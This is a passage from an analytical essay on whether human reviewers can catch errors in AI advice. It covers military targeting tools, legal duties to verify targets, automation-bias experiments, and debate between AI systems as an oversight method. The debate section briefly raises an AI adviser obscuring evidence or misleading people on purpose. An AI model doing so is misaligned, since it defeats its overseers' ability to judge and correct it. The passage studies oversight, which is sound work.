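According to +972, the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system had classified about 90 percent of them correctly. If this rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

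Confirming that the target is male can catch an error only when the target is a woman. The sources also described men who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. An officer could have found some of these mistakes with more time, but not in 20 seconds.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine independently whether each target meets the legal definitions. This conflicts with the sources' account, and outsiders cannot see the files that would settle the matter. The sources were anonymous, but they described the review in detail. The military described what its directives require, but not how long officers actually spent reviewing targets.

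A second Israeli system, called Habsora or the Gospel, combines intelligence from several sources to recommend targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that such a system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army used to find 50 a year. People formally authorize the strikes, but Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that the process is designed to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

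An increase of this size can cancel out a large gain in accuracy. Suppose analysts find 50 targets a year and misidentify 20 percent of them, while software finds 100 a day and misidentifies only 5 percent. The analysts make 10 mistakes a year, and the software makes 5 a day. If the army attacks most of these targets, it kills far more people by mistake when it uses the more accurate method.

### Ukraine, Iran and military exercises

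Much less is publicly known about how people review advice in other conflicts. Human Rights Watch describes target recognition and weapon guidance systems in Ukraine that make it easier to use lethal force. Many of these are built into drones, which makes them closer to autonomous weapons than to systems that advise a person. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, a US software company, said in 2023 that it was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. He did not say how often the software's suggestions were wrong, and he had a commercial interest in the claim.

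In the US-led campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. To test that claim, investigators would need to know what the software recommended in each case and what other information the officers had seen.

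Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that in military exercises, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the Maven software. A targeting officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it, which works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

Soldiers could check advice about a tank because they could look at the same image and were better than the software at recognizing what it showed. The software has probably improved since then, and once it outperforms soldiers, having them look at the image will add much less. Advice that a person belongs to an armed group is harder to check even now, because no image shows membership.

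Armies want even faster targeting. In a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, British forces tried out ASGARD, a prototype meant to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. A person reportedly still approves attacks.

### What the duty to verify requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC considers this duty customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States and Israel. The duty applies whether the information came from a scout or a computer.

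A lawyer defending a commander who approved an uncheckable recommendation would start with the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances. Commanders have always relied on informants, intercepted calls and analysts whose work they cannot check themselves. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law allows people to rely on automated tools to some extent when making these judgments. If tests show that a tool is wrong about 5 percent of targets and the army's analysts about 15 percent, a commander who relies on the analysts will approve three times as many mistakes. The lawyer would argue that testing the source is therefore a way of verifying the target, and probably the best one available.

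A lawyer for the victims would answer that the duty concerns this particular target, and a good average doesn't show whether this house is one of the exceptions. Human Rights Watch objects that such a commander applies the law to a representation of the situation that they cannot test. The protocol also requires people to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt. A commander can question a human analyst, who may remember that the informant had a grudge against the target's family. The commander can question a language model too, but its answers come from the same source as the recommendation.

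The case against the commander is stronger whenever the army could have done more to check the advice. The duty to do "everything feasible" covers reading the output carefully, but also steps such as sending a drone, waiting until morning or asking a second source. The staff may be able to check in two hours what a commander cannot check in two minutes. If the army had those two hours, approving the strike without using them breaches the duty, even if the tool is excellent.

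Human Rights Watch adds that an army cannot excuse missing precautions by pointing to time pressure it created itself, citing a 2025 study by the international lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo on the legal challenges of advisory systems throughout the targeting process. This argument matters here because an army that sets a pace of one target every 20 seconds has itself made the advice impossible to check.

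A second source helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them. A ground patrol confirms 90 percent of the correct identifications and 20 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 810 correct targets and 20 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10 to 2.4 percent. A second program that uses the same phone data might confirm 90 percent of both groups, and the error rate would stay at 10 percent.

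Sometimes no further check is feasible. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, and the army has tested its tool under similar conditions, a commander can probably meet the duty by relying on the tool's record. The same reliance seems hard to justify for a name on a list that officers compiled over several weeks.

If the remaining doubt is substantial, the commander should not attack. The law does not specify how much doubt is too much. When 10 percent of the recommendations are wrong and the commander cannot tell which, the earlier calculation implies rejecting them all if killing a civilian by mistake is more than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Many people would consider it much worse, though a spared militant may go on to kill civilians.

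### Judging proportionality and testing the software

Commanders must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Applying this rule requires both factual estimates and a value judgment. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the commander must decide whether their deaths would be excessive.

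The commander can make that value judgment without being able to check the estimate, but any error in the estimate carries over into the decision. Knowing the typical size of the error helps. Suppose the software predicts three civilian deaths, and investigations of earlier strikes found that the real number was at least three times the estimate in a tenth of cases. The commander should then also consider the possibility of nine or more deaths. Error rates like this can be calculated only if someone counted the dead after earlier strikes. Armies often cannot do so in enemy territory, and they do not always try.

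A commander also needs to know how the software performs before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. According to Blanchard and Bruun, this requirement clearly applies to autonomous weapons, but it is uncertain how far it applies to advisory software. The ICRC argues that states should review software that is built into a weapon platform or influences how they use weapons.

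This is a sensible reading, since software that selects targets can affect civilians as much as the choice of bomb does. A review could also establish the software's error rate, which a commander under fire has no time to investigate. However, Human Rights Watch warns that armies are deploying systems faster than anyone can test them, and that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. For example, a tool that is right 95 percent of the time in a desert could do much worse in a crowded city.

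### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made more specific commitments about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use them. This commitment rules out letting a machine launch the weapons by itself, but leaves open how much the person deciding may rely on a machine's warning.

Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, when they promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and launch advice. But the promise still requires only that people be involved, so an officer who passes on an alarm that nobody can check might satisfy it.

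Reviewers who cannot inspect a warning system can still catch its errors if they have independent reasons to doubt it, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought that a real attack would involve far more, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he correctly reported a false alarm. An officer whose satellite data, radar data and strategic assessment all pass through one AI system may have no independent reason to doubt it.

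### Proposals for advisory systems

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure that such systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and operate at a speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities. States would also have to ensure that people make informed decisions on the use of force after deliberation. The two groups also want states to disclose what role AI plays in their use of force.

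The condition about speed and scale is the most directly relevant to uncheckable advice because it limits the workload as well as the software. An army could not comply by letting an officer refuse a target but allowing only 20 seconds to decide. Article 36's older demand that operators know why an object has been suggested as a target would complement this condition, since officers need both a reason they can test and the time to test it.

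The proposal is less clear about what makes AI the "basis" for a decision. An army could say that its software merely informs the officer, as the Israeli military said about Lavender. A usable rule would have to specify what evidence from other sources the officer needs before approving an attack.

Several states oppose new rules even for autonomous weapons, and their objections would apply at least as strongly to AI advice on targets. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for more restrictions. It wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. Turkey said for the record that the references to control and judgment in the expert group's report create no legal standards beyond existing law. It also rejected any reading that would require states to share source code or training data.

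These states are right that the duty to verify already covers AI advice. But Russia's position would let each army decide, usually in secret, what counts as adequate verification. Without access to test results or review times, other states and the victims cannot establish whether the army did everything feasible.

Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments: include advisory systems in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. The existing talks already have members, experts and draft language on automation bias. But the members took three years to agree on elements for autonomous weapons alone, and adding advisory systems would give reluctant states more to dispute. A separate process could address questions such as review times and evidence, though it would have to start almost from the beginning.

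One military objection to the moratorium is that it could remove tools that protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun mention suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. States could address part of this objection by exempting software that only gives reasons not to attack. If a program warns that a building may be a clinic and the commander cannot check the warning, heeding it usually means a missed or delayed strike, whereas acting on an equally uncheckable recommendation to bomb the building could kill patients.

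## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong advice

Most of the rules described so far assume that a reviewer will notice at least some of a system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people wrong advice and recording how often they follow it. The results vary a lot. In one trial, pathologists adopted very few of a system's errors, while in another, people choosing job candidates copied a biased system almost exactly.

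### Doctors with a language model

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half could see the advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

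Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the average probably understates the effect of the errors on those cases. If all of the loss came from those three, it was about 28 points on each. Every physician could consult ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians who could consult unaltered advice from a language model scored 27.5 points higher than colleagues with conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it.

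In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when doctors change their minds. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

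The citations mattered most when the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no citation supporting CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought there was one. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

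Trusting the citations was generally reasonable, since CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66 percent of the others. But that reliability also makes wrong answers with supporting citations harder to catch.

Despite the paper's title, the physicians relied on CORA too little, at least if accuracy is all that matters. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians' final decisions were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. If they had copied every CORA answer, they would have made 36 fewer mistakes.

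They could not have known this in advance. The questions came from public tests, which the underlying model may have seen in training. On new case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model answered only 62 percent of open-ended questions correctly. A doctor who had read only the first figure would have trusted CORA too much on new cases.

### Recruitment and the courts

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job applicants for an interview and gave them four minutes per job. Four applicants were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. A simulated AI system recommended applicants, and the degree of racial bias in its recommendations varied.

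Without AI recommendations, participants favored white applicants for high-status jobs about half the time. That share rose to 90 percent when the AI system recommended only white applicants and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white applicants. When the system was moderately biased, participants favored white applicants about as often as it did. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted toward them.

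The participants were not recruiters and had no stake in the outcome. The design also gave them little reason to reject the recommendation, because all four qualified applicants were acceptable and the recommendation could break the tie. The discrimination becomes clear only when someone adds up many choices, which a reviewer who sees one job at a time cannot do. The University of Washington (2025) mentions a survey in which 80 percent of organizations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

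In the courts, people also miss errors that are easy to check. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases in which lawyers or litigants filed AI-drafted submissions with invented sources, although looking up a source usually takes minutes. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and other errors. These cases show that review can fail but not how often, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers and judges catch in time.

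A much larger experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured judges' productivity. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and only a general course on technology and law, and the third took the general course without the assistant. A district with median exposure to judges from the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with no exposure, a difference equal to 6.3 percent of the average district's yearly total. Appeals also fell slightly. These results are encouraging, but appeals measure quality only indirectly. A litigant who loses because of a subtle mistake may not recognize it, or may not be able to afford an appeal.

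### Earlier experiments

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made a clear difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
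|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20 percent of the wrong suggestions and departed from about 20 percent of the right ones, so their disagreement was almost no help in telling which suggestions were wrong. The very experienced group corrected wrong suggestions about 2.6 times as often as it departed from right ones. By the earlier override calculation, that ratio is just high enough to improve on a system that is wrong 30 percent of the time. Because the scale has several categories, some radiologists may also have noticed a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong rating.

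Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. It also tended to lose in decision tasks, the kind that human-oversight laws mostly cover.

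Some trials with doctors fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. These physicians scored only about 2 points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

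Physicians who oversee AI might make care worse in some areas of medicine, according to an essay in the medical journal JAMA reported by Medical Economics. This could well be true of average accuracy, but it is a weaker argument against a doctor who intervenes only to stop an obvious disaster, because such interventions are too rare to affect the average much.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers who know that a mistake could kill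 someone.

### Reviewers who reject advice

The best-known evidence in favor of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

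The staff were doing their ordinary work and did not know that anyone would later study the fault, so this is stronger evidence than most laboratory results. But they also had independent information from the caller's allegations and the family's records, so an oddly low score for a family with a long history could look suspicious. The fault also affected the tool's input data, and staff might find it much harder to notice that a model gives correct data the wrong weight.

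Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow predictions that matched ethnic stereotypes, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. This effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants soon after a national scandal over false fraud accusations against parents who received childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more careful, in which case the result might not last.

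*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found that professionals often ignored good advice. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and earned money according to how the applicants performed. Most would have earned more by always following the AI system's advice, but even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time.

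Some participants had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a discriminatory one that favored men and Germans. The two groups followed their system's advice about equally often. Participants slightly favored women without AI but favored men with the discriminatory system, so its bias affected the results even though people rejected much of its advice. The discriminatory system was also more accurate in the researchers' tests, so participants who cared mainly about their earnings had some reason to follow it.

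Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists examine the tissue themselves, so they can compare the prediction with what they see.

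*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from ordinary clinics. It describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot used in referrals to specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA from those of doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. This suggests the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but it does not show whether they noticed its errors.

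People seem to resist wrong advice best when they have their own evidence, such as a phone call or a tissue sample, and worst when the options look equally good or the task exceeds their skill. This pattern fits most of these results, but the experiments also differ in the system's accuracy, the participants' incentives and how often the advice was wrong.

### Whether warnings, training and explanations help

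The Joint Research Centre's experiment included a warning much more specific than the AI Act requires. The researchers told participants using the discriminatory system that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants followed it as often as others followed the fair system. In interviews, some said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which a general warning provides.

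The evidence on training is mixed. Physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to planted errors after the 20-hour course, but all participants took it, so they might have done even worse without it. Mehmood and colleagues found that training on JudgeGPT led judges to use it more for improving and summarizing text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. Such training may be more useful than a lesson on automation bias because it reduces how much uncheckable advice people ask for.

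Explanations have done little to help reviewers catch wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians patient cases with predictions from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by over 11 points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and by about 9 points when the researchers added explanations of how the model had reached its prediction. With an unbiased model, predictions and explanations together improved accuracy by over 4 points. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

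Confidence scores, which estimate how likely each output is to be correct, could in principle help more because they differ from case to case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested them in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), where online participants predicted people's incomes. Participants relied on the system more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One possible reason is that when people struggle with the same cases as the system, their own judgment is no better than its low-confidence outputs. The scores also come from the system itself, so they don't help reviewers catch errors it makes with high confidence.

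Asking people to decide before they see the advice has somewhat better support. In two experiments on fictitious criminal cases, wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier meals with AI advice. They tried several ways to make people think first, including asking for a decision before showing the advice. Taken together, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

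It does not always matter whether doctors give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources. Answering first also has limits as a safeguard. Physicians in the dermatology study always answered before seeing the AI's advice, but they still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

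In a 2026 trial, about 100 law students used AI either from the start or only as a final editor, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used it early did better on later work, even without AI. This is a reason not to delay AI in every task. But the trial measured the quality of legal work, and an assistant that improves a memo may also introduce an error the student misses.

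An initial decision is still useful as a record. If a welfare officer writes "genuine" before seeing a fraud score and "fraudulent" afterwards, an auditor can ask what changed the officer's mind, and can conclude that the officer did not check the score if it is the only reason the officer can give.

### What an override rate shows

Figures from real agencies often show that staff very rarely override a system's output. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff changed fewer than one in a hundred of its classifications. In Spain, police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will face another attack. The auditing organization Eticas reported in 2022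 that officers kept the computed score in about 95 percent of cases.

The EDPS says that officers "frequently" followed HART, Durham's risk tool, but gives no rate. Even exact rates, like those from Poland and Spain, do not distinguish deferring to a tool from agreeing with it for good reason. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that common measures such as trust and reliance often do not show when AI is useful to clinicians.

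Suppose two welfare offices each receive 1,000 fraud flags, of which 50 are wrong, and each office overrides 30. In the first office, 27 of the overridden flags are wrong. In the second, officers choose which flags to override at random, so only about one or two of them are wrong. Both offices have an override rate of 3 percent, but the first catches more than half of the errors and the second almost none.

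An auditor could tell the offices apart by thoroughly reinvestigating the 30 overridden claims in each. Comparing the errors that officers missed would take more work, because only about 2.4 percent of approved flags would be wrong in the first office and 5 percent in the second. The auditor would need to reinvestigate several hundred approved flags to be reasonably sure of the difference.

The tests described earlier, in which officers decide without seeing the score or face planted errors, can also help. An agency can change the score slightly and see whether decisions change with it, or study real faults after they occur, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. A planted error must not reach the claimant, so the agency would have to correct it before anyone stopped a payment.

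Comparing outcomes after officers accepted recommendations with outcomes after they overrode them can mislead, though it seems easier than running an experiment. If police release a suspect despite a high risk score and he does not reoffend, the override looks right, but if they detain him, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Officers may also override mainly when they know something unusual about a case, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would do in other cases.

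### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Researchers can count the errors a reviewer catches only if they know which advice was wrong, so they choose tasks with known answers, such as exam questions, mammograms with an established rating or biographies of fictitious defendants. Someone with enough time, skill or evidence can check the advice in these tasks, even if the participants cannot. Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are and on whether overseers can identify them. They add that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible.

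Reviewers missed wrong diagnoses under these conditions, which gives no reason to expect them to notice a wrong ten-year forecast. The pathologists caught most of the system's errors because they could look at the tissue. A finance minister reviewing a forecast has nothing equivalent to look at, so the pathologists' success is not evidence that the minister would catch errors too.

Many experiments also make wrong advice easier to catch than it would be at work. Participants usually know that researchers are studying their decisions. The advice was wrong in 30 percent of the later mammograms and half of the cases in Pakistan, while a good system in daily use might be wrong in 2 percent. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept errors. The pathology trial is a partial exception because its system was wrong in only 2.3 percent of observations.

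In other respects, the experiments may be too pessimistic. Participants in online studies have little reason to try hard, and a doctor with a real patient can order another test or call a colleague. Many of the trials also used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current systems. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may find the remaining ones harder to recognize.

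If reviewers cannot check a piece of advice, they cannot tell whether it is right, so measuring how often they catch errors would be pointless. It would be more useful to measure whether they realize they cannot tell. The dermatologists who read a citation as support for a wrong answer probably believed they had checked the answer. A minister could make the same mistake after reading a long, well-sourced justification for a fiscal plan, and might then stop looking for other safeguards.

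Researchers don't need to know the right answer to test whether reviewers catch wrong advice. They can give similar people opposite advice on the same question. Wilson and colleagues came close to this by varying which of several equally qualified applicants the system recommended. A finance ministry could show half of its senior staff a plan that raises fuel taxes and the other half a plan that cuts them, each with an equally polished justification from the same system. If nine in ten people in each group endorsed the plan they were shown as the best available, their approval would be almost no evidence of a plan's quality, and the ministry still would not know which plan was better.

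## Rules that do not depend on one person's judgement of the output

If a reviewer would approve almost any well-argued plan, lawmakers cannot rely on that approval to limit the harm from bad advice. They could require evidence that review works, involve other institutions or machines, or require advice that a computer can check. They could also decide in advance what anyone may do with the advice.

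### Proof that review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The policies nevertheless make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which helps agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. None of the policies required anyone to test human review before relying on it.

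Green would replace this with "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and give empirical evidence for any human review it plans. If none exists, it would have to run experiments in which people work with the algorithm. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

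In the benefits case, such an experiment might show that officers reject correct fraud flags as often as wrong ones. If so, the agency could no longer present its officers as a safeguard. It could still defend the tool on the grounds that only 5 percent of its flags are wrong, but the public would know that nobody corrects those errors. Debating the tool on those terms would be more honest than debating whether a human has the final say.

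EU law permits these experiments but does not clearly require them. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe their oversight measures before they first use most Annex III systems, but it does not explicitly require them to test those measures. Langer and colleagues note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, in less specific terms than the AI Act. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review in the United States as "quickly becoming the default answer" for AI in government.

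Green's approach works only where researchers can find out which advice was wrong. The agency also has a reason to test its officers on errors that are easy to catch, so someone else should choose the test cases.

### Distrust as a design principle

The legal scholar Johann Laux argues for "institutionalised distrust" in human oversight. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who thought that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. For AI, this means lawmakers should not assume that reviewers are competent or have the right incentives. Laux's remedies include rotating auditors, group decisions, limits on each institution's power and rights of appeal.

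These remedies have drawbacks. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business may judge it too leniently, but a new auditor knows less about the system.

Group decisions can also be worse than individual ones. Laux would add a third person to the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification if the rule's aim is better judgment, because two people are too few to gain much from pooling their views. Suppose three officers vote on each fraud flag and make mistakes independently. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. But if the tool's errors are hard to spot and each officer notices only 40 percent of them, the majority notices about 35 percent.

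Other checks work on many cases at once. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer, a systemic layer and a compliance layer. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, a system designer might watch for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining. The AI Act allows all of this oversight, and its monitoring duties require some of it.

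A regulator could go further and license an advisory system for a particular use only after the system has built up a good record, much as the FDA does for some medical software. The reviewer would then not have to judge the system's reliability without help.

But a good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence about rare ones. A system that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of making none in a trial of 1,000 cases.

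The record may also stop applying when the cases change. Suppose that among the claimants a fraud tool flags, 60 percent of those who find work through apps are flagged by mistake, compared with 1 percent of the rest. If app workers make up 1 percent of flagged claimants, the overall error rate is 1.6 percent, and the tool would easily qualify for a license. If they later make up half, the same tool will have an error rate of about 30 percent.

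In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to using economic models to choose policy. People adapt their behavior to policy, so a relationship that held under the old taxes may not hold under new ones. A model's excellent record of forecasting revenue from existing taxes is therefore limited evidence of how well it will forecast revenue from an untried tax.

A regulator could restrict the license to the kinds of cases in the record. Someone would still have to recognize when a case is of a new kind, and a busy officer may not.

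### Debates between AI systems

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer. Consultancy resembles ordinary AI advice, except that researchers typically make the system defend the wrong answer half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds with one or two AI advisers. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptics. Debate between two advisers raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

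The single adviser was often persuasive even when wrong. People switched to the right answer in 75 percent of sessions when it correctly contradicted them, and those who had been right gave up their answer in 51 percent of sessions when it wrongly contradicted them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier consultancies with human judges, many mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. It also notes that a model's answers can influence which questions come next, so a minister who questions the system at length may still never reach the weak point in its advice.

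These results do not show that debate is always better than a single adviser. The published counts from the COVID-19 experiment imply that people were right in about 84 percent of sessions when the single adviser was right, and in 37 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, people with an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time would be right about 82 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after a debate. A single adviser would produce better results than debate on average if it was right more than about 70 percent of the time. Debate is most useful when the adviser is often wrong, or when there is reason to fear it is misleading people on purpose.

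*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer experiment that collected 507 human judgments on scientific and technological topics few people know well. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it at about 50 percent. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and chance could explain the 9-point gap between the two final scores in groups that small. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6 percent is only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

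Pooling judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

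### Critics, and who checks them

A simpler method is to have one system propose an answer and another criticize it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming and logic problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

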